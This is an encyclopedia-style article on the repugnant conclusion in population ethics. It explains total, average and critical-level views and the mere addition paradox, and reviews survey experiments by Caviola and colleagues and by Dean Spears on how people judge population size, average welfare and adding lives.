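# Empirical and psychological studies of intuitions about the repugnant conclusion

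## The repugnant conclusion and why intuitions about it matter

The repugnant conclusion is the claim that, for any population whose members all have excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though every life in it is barely worth living. It belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) named the claim and gave it its standard form in *Reasons and Persons*, with a starting population of at least ten billion. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, had already come close to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), Sidgwick saw that on utilitarian principles a population should grow past the point where average happiness is highest, until total happiness is at its maximum.

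Many philosophers find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable and reject theories that imply it. Since the 2010s, psychologists and economists have asked members of the public about cases of this kind.

Both groups describe lives by their welfare, or how well a life goes for the person living it. A life at zero, the neutral level, is neither worth living nor worth not living. Lives above zero are good for the people living them, and lives below zero are bad. In the nine experiments of *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), and told participants that someone at +1 feels only slightly better than neutral.

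Suppose that in outcome A, ten billion people live at level 100, for a total welfare of 1 trillion. In outcome Z, 2 trillion people live at level 1, for a greater total of 2 trillion. However good the lives in A are, enough lives at any level above zero will add up to more. Parfit compared Z to a vast heap of milk bottles, each with a single drop in it, which together hold more milk than a few full ones.

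Life in Z might contain ecstasies that only just make up for its agonies, or it might be uniformly drab. Parfit chose the drab version. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986), he described people to whom nothing bad ever happens, but who have only "muzak and potatoes". He later found this too simple, observing in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016) that some people in such conditions would compose long poems and live fairly well, while others would find their lives worse than nothing. He suggested imagining psychologically simpler beings instead. This is a problem for surveys, because a respondent who pictures grinding hardship may be judging lives that are worse than nothing.

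### Three ways to rank populations

The repugnant conclusion follows from the total view, on which one population is better than another if its sum of welfare is greater. For n people with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ, the value of the population is

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

which makes Z (2 trillion) better than A (1 trillion).

An obvious alternative is the average view, on which the better population is the one with more welfare per person:

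V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

On the average view, A scores 100 and Z scores 1, however large Z grows. The repugnant conclusion no longer follows, but Parfit thought the view had absurd implications. Suppose Adam and Eve had wonderful lives. On the average view, it would be worse if a billion billion other people also lived, all of them almost as well off. And since the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision.

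Critical-level views keep the sum but subtract a constant, c, from each person's welfare:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

The constant c is the critical level, the welfare that a new life must exceed before adding it makes the world better. If c is 0, this is the total view. With c at 10, A is worth 10 billion × 90, or 900 billion. Each person in Z contributes 1 − 10 = −9, so Z is worth −18 trillion and gets worse with every addition. But the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that a conclusion similar to the repugnant one still follows. Here, any population of more than 900 billion people at level 11 is better than A. That may be tolerable if lives at level 11 are fairly good. However, the higher one sets c to make it tolerable, the more lives worth living make the world worse when added.

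The average view and the critical-level view also imply what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones. Suppose 100 million people at −10 join the ten billion in A. The average drops from 100 to about 98.9. If ten billion people at level 50 had joined instead, the average would have dropped to 75, so the average view favors adding the unhappy people. On the critical-level view with c at 10, adding the 100 million unhappy people lowers the value of the world by 2 billion, while adding a billion people at level 5, whose lives are worth living, lowers it by 5 billion. In his 2016 article, Parfit called Arrhenius's name for this unfair, because people who hold a critical-level view would still regret the existence of those who suffer, but he could not see how the view could be true. *The Repugnant, the Sadistic,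 and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues, to the contrary, that the sadistic conclusion may threaten critical-level views less than it appears to.

### The mere addition paradox

Parfit's mere addition paradox is an argument that giving up the total view is not enough to escape the repugnant conclusion. Mere addition means adding people whose lives are worth living while leaving everyone else exactly as well off. Parfit drew his populations as blocks without numbers, but numbers are easy to supply.

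1. **From A to A+.** Start with ten billion people at level 100 and add ten billion more at level 50. Parfit imagined the two groups on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it, so that neither knows of the other and the inequality involves no injustice. Is A+ worse than A? That would mean it would have been better if the extra people had never existed, although their lives are well worth living and harm nobody. Parfit thought that most people could not honestly believe this.
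2. **From A+ to B.** Now let changes in the environment bring everyone to level 80. The better-off lose 20 each and the equally numerous worse-off gain 30 each. B has a higher total than A+, a higher average and no inequality. To deny that B is better, one would apparently have to hold that what matters most is the condition of the best-off people, a view that Parfit called Elitist.
3. **From B back to A.** If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. Yet most people, Parfit supposed, believe that twenty billion people at 80 are worse than ten billion at 100. At least one of these three beliefs must go.
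4. **Repeat.** Add another group to B at half of everyone's current level, then equalise again. Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by a fifth. After twenty rounds there are about 10 quadrillion people living at level 1.15, and the argument has arrived at Z.

The last step has a gap, because the reasoning shows that B is not worse than A but doesn't show that B is better. To conclude that Z is better than A, one must add either that A+ is better than A or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies, that any two populations are fully comparable. Without full comparability, "not worse than" need not be transitive. In Parfit's example, being a fairly successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, but the fairly successful writer still does worse than the slightly more successful one.

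The three formulas give these values for the first round:

| Outcome | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 | 0.9 trillion |
| A+: 10 billion at 100, 10 billion at 50 | 1.5 trillion | 75 | 1.3 trillion |
| B: 20 billion at 80 | 1.6 trillion | 80 | 1.4 trillion |

A defender of the total view accepts every step and therefore the repugnant conclusion. A defender of the average view rejects the step from A to A+, because the newcomers lower the average, but accepts the step from A+ to B. A defender of the critical-level view objects to adding people only when they would live below c. If c is 10, that first happens in the ninth round, when the newcomers would live at about 8.4. By then, this defender has already agreed that a population of 2.56 trillion at about level 17 is better than A.

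Parfit looked for the mistake in the equalising steps. He suggested that the best things in life disappear somewhere on the way down from A, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice. Losing them might make a change for the worse even if it brings great net benefits to the people it affects. In the 1986 essay, Parfit conceded that this view, which he called Perfectionism, sometimes seemed "crazy" to him, though not monstrous in the way that Elitism is.

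### Neutrality and the asymmetry

Much of the argument depends on whether adding a person with a good life makes the world better. According to the intuition of neutrality, it makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed this in a slogan that almost everyone in the field quotes, saying he was in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people".

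Neutrality offers limited help with the paradox. Someone who holds it agrees that A+ is not worse than A, so if B is better than A+, they cannot say that B is worse than A. Greaves also concludes, using an argument from the philosopher John Broome, that neutrality cannot mean that the worlds with and without an added person are equally good. If it did, a world with an added person at level 5 would be exactly as good as the original world, and so would a world in which the same person lives at level 100. The two enlarged worlds would then be equally good, but the one with the happier person is plainly better. Defenders of neutrality need some other account of it, such as that the original and enlarged worlds are not comparable.

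Hardly anyone is neutral about creating people with bad lives. The asymmetry is the view that we have a reason not to create a person whose life would be bad, but no reason to create a person just because their life would be good. Parfit illustrated it with two imagined children. One would live only a few years, in pain that nobody could wholly relieve, and it would clearly be wrong to conceive him knowingly. The other would have a life well worth living, and many people believe that his parents have no moral reason to have him.

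### Intuitions as evidence

The case against the repugnant conclusion rests on people's reaction to it, since none of this arithmetic shows that it is false. Parfit argued in 1984 that anyone who firmly believes A is better than Z has good reason to reject a principle that ranks Z higher. In his 1986 essay, he repeatedly appeals to what "most of us" believe about Z, A+ and Elitism. These are claims about what people believe, and Parfit had no survey to support them. On a related question, he offered only an informal count. He held that the objection to a choice that lowers the quality of life in the far future is just as strong when the choice is worse for no one, and reported that he knew of some people who rejected this view and more who accepted it.

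Much in population ethics depends on this reaction. Philosophers have proved a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that no ranking of populations can satisfy every item on some list of attractive conditions. Every list includes avoiding the repugnant conclusion, or something close to it, so a person willing to accept the conclusion can escape all the theorems at once. Greaves writes that choosing a theory here seems to mean choosing which intuition one is "least unwilling to give up". If so, it matters how strong each intuition is and how widely people share it. But Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that no plausible theory avoids every version of the conclusion, so philosophers should stop requiring theories to avoid it.

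Psychology can help answer three questions: whether most people share the reaction, whether it survives reflection, and what produces it. If most people do not share it, philosophers cannot appeal to what "most of us" believe, although they could still appeal to personal conviction. A judgment that fades when people stop to think is weaker evidence than one that persists. If the reaction comes from a known error, perhaps a failure to grasp very large numbers, it may be open to a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less trust because of the process that produced it. Parfit was confident in 1984 that we can grasp the numbers involved. To imagine Z, he wrote, we need only imagine a life barely worth living and then imagine that there are very many of them, and "this we can do".

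However, a survey answer is not quite the same as an intuition. Some philosophers think intuitions are simply beliefs, while others think an intuition is how a claim strikes a person before they decide whether to accept it. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that their studies mostly record beliefs, which they assume people usually form without much reflection.

It also matters whether a study asks which outcome is better or what someone ought to do. Parfit said that A was better than Z in the sense in which it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 had never happened, which is not a judgment about anyone's conduct. Judgments about acts also depend on other things, such as rights, promises and the burden on the person acting. In the footbridge case, many people refuse to push one man to his death to save several others, and they can refuse while agreeing that fewer deaths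 would be the better outcome. Caviola and colleagues mostly asked which of two populations was better, or which one participants would prefer to come into existence, whereas the economist Dean Spears asked what was morally relevant to a couple deciding whether to have another child. A respondent can consistently say that the world would be better with one more happy child in it and that the couple has no duty to have one.

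## Studies that ask people to compare whole populations

The most direct way to check Parfit's claims about "most of us" is to describe two populations of different sizes and ask people to choose. In *Making people happy or making happy people*, Spears (2017) did this in three studies, which compared a smaller population with a higher average income to a larger one with a lower average income. Participants gave some weight to both size and income, but their answers varied a good deal with the question. Income is also a poor stand-in for welfare, and as Caviola and colleagues point out, it is unclear how happy participants imagined people at each income to be. Someone who pictured the poorer population as miserable could choose the richer one whether they held the total view or the average view.

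In a further study, Spears left out incomes and asked participants to rank six populations, with ties allowed. Each population had either "10 billion" or "many more" people, and everyone in a given population had a bad, good or excellent life. The total view implies that more excellent lives are better than fewer, but only 46% of participants ranked them that way, and 35% did so for good lives. For bad lives, 69% ranked fewer above more. The average view implies that numbers make no difference among lives of the same quality, and only 12% answered that way.

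These rankings come close to testing the repugnant conclusion but do not test it directly. They give no figure for "many more" or for the gap between a good life and an excellent one, so a participant who ranked ten billion excellent lives above many more good ones may have assumed that the smaller population had the greater total wellbeing. Some participants also wrote that they worried about overpopulation. Anyone who thinks that ten billion people are too many for the Earth has a reason to rank "many more" lower, however good the extra lives are.

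A scale without a clear neutral level causes a similar problem. In a 2015 study, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom used a scale from 1 (very sad) to 5 (very happy), and the vast majority of participants preferred one person at 5 to fifteen people at 1. Caviola and colleagues note that participants may have taken "very sad" to mean a life worse than nothing, in which case the total view gives the same answer as the average view.

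### Equal averages, different sizes

In four of their nine experiments (3a to 3d), Caviola and colleagues asked American paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare imaginary civilisations. In Study 3a, 789 participants (after exclusions) read about pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size, one having ten times as many people as the other. For about half of the participants, everyone in both civilisations was happy, and for the rest, everyone was unhappy. The civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. The researchers asked: "If only one civilization could come into existence, which would you prefer?" Answers ran from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 for no preference.

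Someone who holds the average view should answer 4 every time. Across the three pairs, participants leaned towards the larger happy civilisation (a mean of 4.39) and, more strongly, towards the smaller unhappy one (2.64). But for happy civilisations, the mean fell from 5.12 for 1,000 people against 10,000 to 3.71 for one billion against ten billion, a slight but significant preference for the smaller civilisation. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. For an unhappy one it was 100, although someone thinking only of welfare would have said zero.

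Crowding is an obvious possible explanation. Several participants mentioned it in their comments, despite the stipulations. The researchers excluded 11 people who would not accept the stipulations and 38 who said afterwards that they had not assumed them, but a person can accept that there is no overpopulation and still picture ten billion people as a crowd.

We can look for this in the ratings from the end of the study, when participants rated the same three pairs again, assuming that everyone's life was exactly neutral. On the total view, neutral lives add nothing, so a preference between two neutral civilisations must come from something other than the welfare in them. The first three columns of ratings below come from the paper, and the last two are differences that it does not include.

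| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy | Happy minus neutral | Unhappy minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 | +0.47 | −1.61 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 | +0.35 | −1.42 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 | +0.23 | −1.16 |

Preference for the larger civilisation fell as population size increased in all three conditions, by 1.41 points for happy people, 1.17 for neutral people and 0.72 for unhappy people. This suggests a general dislike of very large populations, which Caviola and colleagues also raise as a possible explanation. Even when the populations were in the billions, participants rated the larger civilisation higher if its people were happy than if they were neutral. The researchers say that participants became more sensitive to suffering as the numbers increased, but the gap between the unhappy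 and neutral ratings shrank, which casts doubt on that reading.

The comparison is rough. The neutral ratings combine answers from people who had just judged happy civilisations and people who had just judged unhappy ones. Participants gave these ratings last, so some may have carried over their earlier answers. Ratings of unhappy civilisations also started nearer the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall. The gap between happy and neutral ratings halves as the populations grow, so a dislike of size may not fully explain the results.

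### Equal totals, different averages

Study 3b, with 825 participants, reversed the design. One civilisation had 4,000 people at level 60 and the other had 6,000 at level 40, so total welfare was 240,000 in both. Two further pairs had the same levels with millions and billions of people. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation (a mean of 2.28 on a scale where 1 was the strongest preference for it), although the total view implies indifference. Other participants chose between 4,000 people at −60 and 6,000 at −40. They preferred the larger population, whose members suffered less, about as strongly.

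Crowding cannot explain this, because the ratings were nearly the same for populations in the thousands as in the billions, and in the unhappy condition people chose the larger population. The critical-level view doesn't fit both choices either. If c is 10, the 4,000 people at 60 are worth 200,000 and the 6,000 at 40 are worth 180,000, which matches the participants' choice. But 4,000 people at −60 are worth −280,000 and 6,000 at −40 are worth −300,000, so the smaller unhappy population should also be better, and participants chose the larger one. Of the three views, only the average view matches both choices.

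The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper. The anonymous second evaluator, in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), praised the experiments as well designed but had serious doubts about the utilitarian framework behind them. One objection concerns Study 3b, which tested participants on the arithmetic after the main task. Although 80% could say which civilisation had the better average, only 47% saw that the totals were equal. More than a third gave the totals as 60 and 40, apparently repeating the happiness level of a single person in each civilisation. A participant who believed that the happier civilisation also had the greater total could hold the total view and still choose it. The evaluator wondered whether the answers were moral intuitions at all or "merely random behavior".

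Random answers would have averaged about 4, not 2.3. The mistake about totals is a more serious problem, but Caviola and colleagues found the same pattern when they reran the analysis with only the participants who had answered all six arithmetic questions correctly. These participants were a minority, at most about a third of the happy condition and a quarter of the unhappy condition, but they knew that the totals were equal and still preferred the better average.

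The evaluator also objected that the happiness scale implies a "hedonic arithmetic" unlike real experience, in which a person at 100 would probably adapt downwards and a person at −50 upwards. If that is right, it is also a problem for Parfit's examples, because the repugnant conclusion could hardly be stated without fixed levels of welfare.

### A thousand people against a billion

The study closest to the repugnant conclusion is 3c, in which 461 participants judged cases where the average and the total pull in opposite directions. One civilisation always had 1,000 people at level 100. The other had more people at a lower level, and participants said which would be better, from 1 (definitely the smaller) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (definitely the larger). The researchers told some participants to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction, and told the others to think "long and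 hard". These are the means for happy civilisations:

| Larger civilisation | Its total, compared with 1,000 people at 100 | Intuition | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants were willing to give up some average welfare for a greater total. They preferred a civilisation of 100,000 people at welfare level 90 to one of 1,000 at level 100, and were roughly undecided when the larger civilisation was at 70. When it was at 50, they preferred the smaller one. The mean stayed on the average view's side of the scale in both the intuitive and reflective groups even when the larger civilisation had a billion people at 50, giving it a total welfare of 50 billion compared with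 100,000 for the smaller one. Increasing the larger civilisation from 100,000 to a billion people raised the intuitive mean by only 0.20 and the reflective mean by 0.27. Raising its welfare level from 50 to 70, with the population fixed at 100,000, raised them by 0.80 and 0.93.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people have a minimum acceptable average, above 50, and that no increase in population size makes up for falling below it. A critical-level view would give the same result only if the critical level were set at about 50, so that adding people even at 49 would make the world worse.

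A dislike of very large populations, whatever their welfare, may explain part of the result. It would lower the ratings of a billion happy people and also count against a billion unhappy ones. This is consistent with the results for unhappy civilisations, where numbers did matter. As the larger population grew from 100,000 to a billion people at −50, participants moved towards preferring 1,000 people at −100, by 0.68 points under intuition and 1.03 under reflection.

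People told to reflect gave answers slightly closer to the total view than people told to hurry. In the happy conditions the difference was between 0.25 and 0.70 points, and across the whole study the instructions accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. No group answered without instructions, so the difference could come from one group thinking harder or from the other being rushed.

No study in the paper compared a population at level 1 with one at level 100. The lowest level for a whole happy population was 40, in Study 3b. Caviola and colleagues think it likely that people would prefer a small population at 100 to an extremely large one at 1, as Parfit supposed, but this is an extrapolation from Study 3c. Part of the extrapolation is fairly safe. Anyone who ranks a thousand people at 100 above a billion at 50, and who agrees that a billion at 50 are better off than a billion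 at 1, should also rank the thousand above the billion at 1, even though the billion have 10,000 times the total happiness. However, the repugnant conclusion is about *some* larger population, with no limit on its size, so a proper test would need a trillion or more people at level 1. Parfit also started from ten billion people, whereas the small civilisation in Study 3c is about the size of a village.

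### Adding people who are less well off

The last experiment, Study 3d, tested the first step of the mere addition paradox, from A to A+. Its 482 participants compared 1,000 people at level 100 with a civilisation of 2,000, half at 100 and half at either 10, 50 or 90. As in Parfit's version, the two groups lived too far apart to meet. Participants first had to accept 0 as the neutral level. Other participants judged a negative version, in which 1,000 people live at −100 and the extra thousand suffer somewhat less. In the table, 1 means the strongest preference for the better average, 7 the strongest preference for the better total, and 4 "equally good".

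| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Happy, intuition | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, intuition | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| ±50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| ±90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Parfit thought that most people could not honestly believe A+ to be worse than A. These participants tended to believe it was worse when the extra people lived at 10, even after reflection. When the extra people lived at 50, the results fit his view better. The reflective mean of 3.86 is statistically indistinguishable from "equally good", and the paradox needs only that A+ is *not worse*. Unlike Parfit's case, the scenario never said that the thousand people at 100 were the same people in both civilisations, so participants may have been comparing two separate societies rather than judging the addition of people to one.

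Participants' preferences in the unhappy cases are harder to defend. Under both sets of instructions, they leaned towards a civilisation with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 over one with only the 1,000 people at −100. The larger civilisation contains all the suffering of the smaller one and nearly as much again, which makes it far worse on the total and critical-level views. Only the average view ranks it as better, because the average rises from −100 to −95.

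Afterwards the researchers asked about the principle, using a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). On average, participants thought it good for new happy people to come into existence even if they are less happy than the current average (mean 4.85), and bad for new unhappy people to come into existence even if they suffer less than the current average (mean 3.31). The dominant answer about the principle therefore contradicted the dominant answer about the cases. Some individuals also contradicted themselves, with 27% of participants in the happy condition and 35% in the unhappy condition siding with the total view on the principle and the average view on the cases.

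It would help to know which answer such people would keep. Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, designed an experiment with 600 participants that prompted them to resolve conflicts of this kind by giving up the principle or revising their judgment of the case, or to let the conflict stand. Study 3d did not offer participants this choice. Its instruction to reflect shifted their answers towards the total view, but again accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Averaged over the three cases, the happy mean rose from 3.33 to 3.91 and the unhappy mean from 2.73 to 3.03, though the unhappy change was not statistically significant on its own.

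### What a mean answer represents

The second evaluator, as Reinstein quotes them, also calls it a statistical fallacy to infer what "people believe" from a mean, since an average of different moral positions "does not represent any actual person's view". A mean of 3.91 could come from participants who all find two civilisations about equally good, or from two groups with opposing views. The standard deviations in Studies 3c and 3d are mostly close to 2 on a seven-point scale, so participants did not all agree.

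In Caviola and colleagues' Study 3d, when the extra people were at ±10, 40% of participants chose the extreme answer for the average view and 7% chose the extreme answer for the total view. At ±50 the shares were 30% and 10%, and at ±90 they were 17% and 16%. Because most participants in each case gave a less extreme answer, the researchers conclude that most people mix the two principles. That conclusion does not follow from these answers alone, because someone who holds only the average view could also give a less extreme answer. When the extra people live at 90, the average drops only from 100 to 95, so that person might well call the smaller civilisation slightly better and choose 3.

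Researchers have to observe each person making many choices to find out which view that person holds. Allanson and Robson (2024) did this in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, asking 115 British adults to divide health resources between groups. They classed 63.3% as maximising total welfare and 21.5% as maximising average welfare.

The evaluator also worries that participants may have reported whatever seemed appropriate, since nobody has experience of choosing between populations. The evaluator thinks this affects the baseline more than the differences between conditions. It is therefore less informative whether a mean falls just above or below 4, but the problem does less to weaken the finding in Study 3c that 20 points of welfare influenced participants more than a ten-thousandfold increase in population size.

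## Studies that ask whether adding lives is good or bad

Participants in Study 3d judged additional happy people more favourably in the abstract than when they compared whole civilisations. In two other experiments, Caviola and colleagues instead asked directly whether adding one person would make a world better or worse.

### One more person

In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of one million people, all at the neutral level. They rated how its overall value would change if it gained one person at level 100, and if it instead gained one person at −100. In Study 2b, each of 369 participants rated only one of these additions, either to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion neutral people. Both groups also rated the addition of a neutral person. In the table, 1 means much worse, 4 equally good and 7 much better.

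| World before the addition | Person at +100 | Person at −100 | Person at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million neutral people (2a) | 5.06 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Empty (2b) | 5.64 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| 10 billion neutral people (2b) | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.04 |

Someone who holds either the intuition of neutrality or the asymmetry should answer 4 for the happy person. Someone who holds the asymmetry should also answer below 4 for the unhappy person. On average, participants thought that adding the happy person made all three worlds better. Their ratings were about as far above 4 for the happy person as they were below 4 for the unhappy person. This surprised Caviola and colleagues, who had expected suffering to count for more. The average answer therefore fits neither neutrality nor the asymmetry, if these are understood as opinions about which outcome is better.

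These means are still consistent with a large neutral group. The mean for the full world would also have been 4.74 if 63% of participants had answered 4 and the other 37% had answered 6. A life at +100 is also the easiest case for the claim that new people make the world better, because the total view, the average view and any ordinary critical-level view all support the claim in that case. A participant could think that adding a person in perfect bliss makes the world better and still be neutral about adding a person whose life is merely good.

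Some defenders of neutrality say that the worlds with and without the new person are not comparable. Participants in Study 2b could answer that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, and only seven did. But Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that someone can think two worlds are not comparable without thinking the question is meaningless.

Participants gave stronger ratings when the world was empty. On the total view, whether the world is empty should make no difference, since a person at 100 adds 100 to the total either way. Caviola and colleagues suggest that participants cared about the average, which goes to 100 in the empty world but rises by only a hundred-millionth of a point in the full one. Concern for the average cannot fully explain the ratings, because such a small rise hardly accounts for a rating of 4.74.

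The last column of the table weakens the evidence for symmetry. Participants in Study 2a thought that even a neutral person slightly improved the world, which is the opposite of what a critical level above zero implies. If we measure from the neutral person's rating instead of from 4, the happy person raised the rating by 0.83 in Study 2a and the unhappy person lowered it by 1.15. The figures are 1.39 and 1.87 for the empty world, and 0.70 and 0.90 for the full one. In each case the unhappy person made about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much difference. Caviola and colleagues report that the symmetry remained when they controlled for the neutral ratings, but their method seems to have adjusted for differences between participants while still measuring from 4. They did not test the gaps calculated here.

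### What share of a world must be happy

Caviola and colleagues expected an asymmetry because they had found one in three earlier experiments. In Study 1a, 474 participants considered a world of 1,000 people, some feeling as people do when falling in love and the rest as people do under torture. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. The mean was 75.6%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who instead considered the share of time that each person spends happy gave almost the same answer, 75.0%. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so these results do not show that people give suffering extra weight.

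In Study 1b, 356 participants saw the scale from −100 to +100 and answered for extreme or mild happiness combined with extreme or mild suffering. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the percentage the total view requires if "mildly" means 10 points from neutral.

| Happy people are | Unhappy people are | Mean answer | Total view requires more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 50% |
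| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 91% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 9% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 50% |

Participants adjusted their answers for intensity in the right direction, but not nearly enough. When the happy people were ecstatic and the unhappy people only mildly unhappy, participants still wanted a clear majority to be happy. When mild happiness had to make up for extreme suffering, they asked for too small a majority. Their average answer implies that a world with 82% of people at +10 and 18% at −100 is positive, but average welfare in that world is about −10, which is bad on both the total view and the average view. These percentages are hard to read as the weights that people give to happiness and suffering. Participants may mostly have been saying how large a majority of happy people they would like.

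Study 1c dealt with intensity more carefully by requiring its 278 participants to accept that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, and that the people in the world would regard an hour of each combined as neutral. The mean fell to 61.8%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, the smallest whole percentage at which happy people outnumber unhappy ones, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. A large minority therefore weighed happiness and suffering equally, and the others' answers raised the mean.

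Even so, the mean answer in Study 1c conflicts with the symmetry reported in Studies 2a and 2b. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge the final state of a population differently from a change to it. Someone might want a surplus of happiness before calling a world good, yet think that each happy newcomer improves it as much as each unhappy newcomer makes it worse. These opinions are compatible only if the values of separate additions don't simply add up. Otherwise, adding 51 happy people and 49 equally unhappy ones to an empty world would have to make it better.

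Study 2b is also some evidence against the explanation. When a person is added to an empty world, the final state contains only that person. If people give suffering extra weight whenever they judge final states, the ratings for the empty world should have been less symmetrical than those for the full world, and they were not. But a one-person world contains no mixture of happy and unhappy people to weigh. A better test would be to add one person at +100 and one at −100 together and ask whether the world had improved.

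In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, the economist Stijn Bruers (2025) praised the research but pointed out that some of its results seem contradictory. In comments that Reinstein quotes, he offers a simpler explanation of the asymmetry, suggesting that the wording of Studies 1a to 1c may have created it. Someone might weigh happiness and suffering equally but call a world "overall positive" only when the balance is clear, say at 60% happy. The same person might call a world "overall negative" only at 60% unhappy. Caviola and colleagues asked only the positive question, so their results cannot distinguish this person from someone who gives suffering extra weight.

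Bruers's explanation fits the weak response to intensity in Study 1b, and Caviola and colleagues say that the ratio can depend heavily on how they frame the question. But their question defined "overall positive" as better to exist than not, which leaves less room for a margin of safety. Asking both questions would settle the matter. If the percentages were mirror images, most of the conflict with Studies 2a and 2b would disappear.

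Bruers also has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry in general. He expects their answers to depend on what other options are available. For example, in the mere addition paradox, a person may be happy to move from A to A+ when those are the only two outcomes. Once B is also available, and the person sees that accepting A+ leads towards Z, they may decide that the extra people were no improvement. This is a serious possibility because, as *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears 2019) points out, leading defences of the asymmetry allow the ranking of two outcomes to depend on which others are available. Studies 2a and 2b did not offer participants a third outcome.

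### Deciding whether to have a child

Spears asked about a family instead of imaginary worlds. Participants read about a happy couple with two children who were deciding whether to conceive a third. They said whether each of several facts should count morally in favour of having the child, against it, or make no difference. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that the child would have an especially bad one. Spears included the rest, such as the child's being good at sports, to make the task seem less strange. A second version used a nine-point scale and only the two facts about how good the child's life would be.

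| Which facts count morally | First version (232 people) | Second version (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good life and the bad life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (the asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

These figures show what share of participants gave each answer, which the means in Studies 2a and 2b do not. Only about one participant in seven gave the answer that matches the asymmetry, although around a fifth thought that a good life made no moral difference. Spears had already excluded the 10% who gave answers such as that a good life counts against having the child, assuming they were not paying attention.

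The order of the questions mattered. In the first version, 79.5% of those who saw the bad life first counted both facts, compared with 67.6% of those who saw the good life first. Spears had predicted this, reasoning that seeing the bad life first prompts people to compare the two cases before they judge the good one.

Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Spears's estimates imply that question order made a difference of about 27 percentage points among people who solved none of the puzzles and about 2 points among those who solved all three. The statistical evidence for this pattern is modest. Spears concludes that some people feel drawn to the asymmetry and overcome it when they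 reflect.

The same estimates also suggest a different reading, that people who did well on the test gave steadier answers but were not generally more inclined to count a good life in favour of having the child. Each extra puzzle solved went with a 7-point lower chance of counting both facts among participants who saw the bad life first, and a chance about 2 points higher among those who saw the good life first.

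In Study 2, each of 426 participants learned only that the child's life would certainly be at a particular step on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). With each step up, the share of participants who counted this in favour of having the child rose by 5.4 percentage points, and the share who counted it against fell by 8.6 points. Participants also counted lives at 8 to 10 in favour more often than lives at 6 or 7, so they were not just checking whether the life would be bad. This is strong evidence against the view that a good life gives no reason to have the child.

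But it fits a weaker asymmetry, in which good lives count for less than bad ones. Spears's fitted lines imply that about 75% of participants would count a life at 0 against having the child, while only about 53% would count a life at 10 in its favour. In Study 1, 79% had counted the good life in favour. The share may have dropped because nobody in Study 2 compared a good life with a bad one. Participants who solved the puzzles beforehand were somewhat more responsive to how good a life was, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

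To test whether participants were considering effects on the rest of the family, Spears ran a third study with 264 people and told half of them that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way. This made no difference to their answers.

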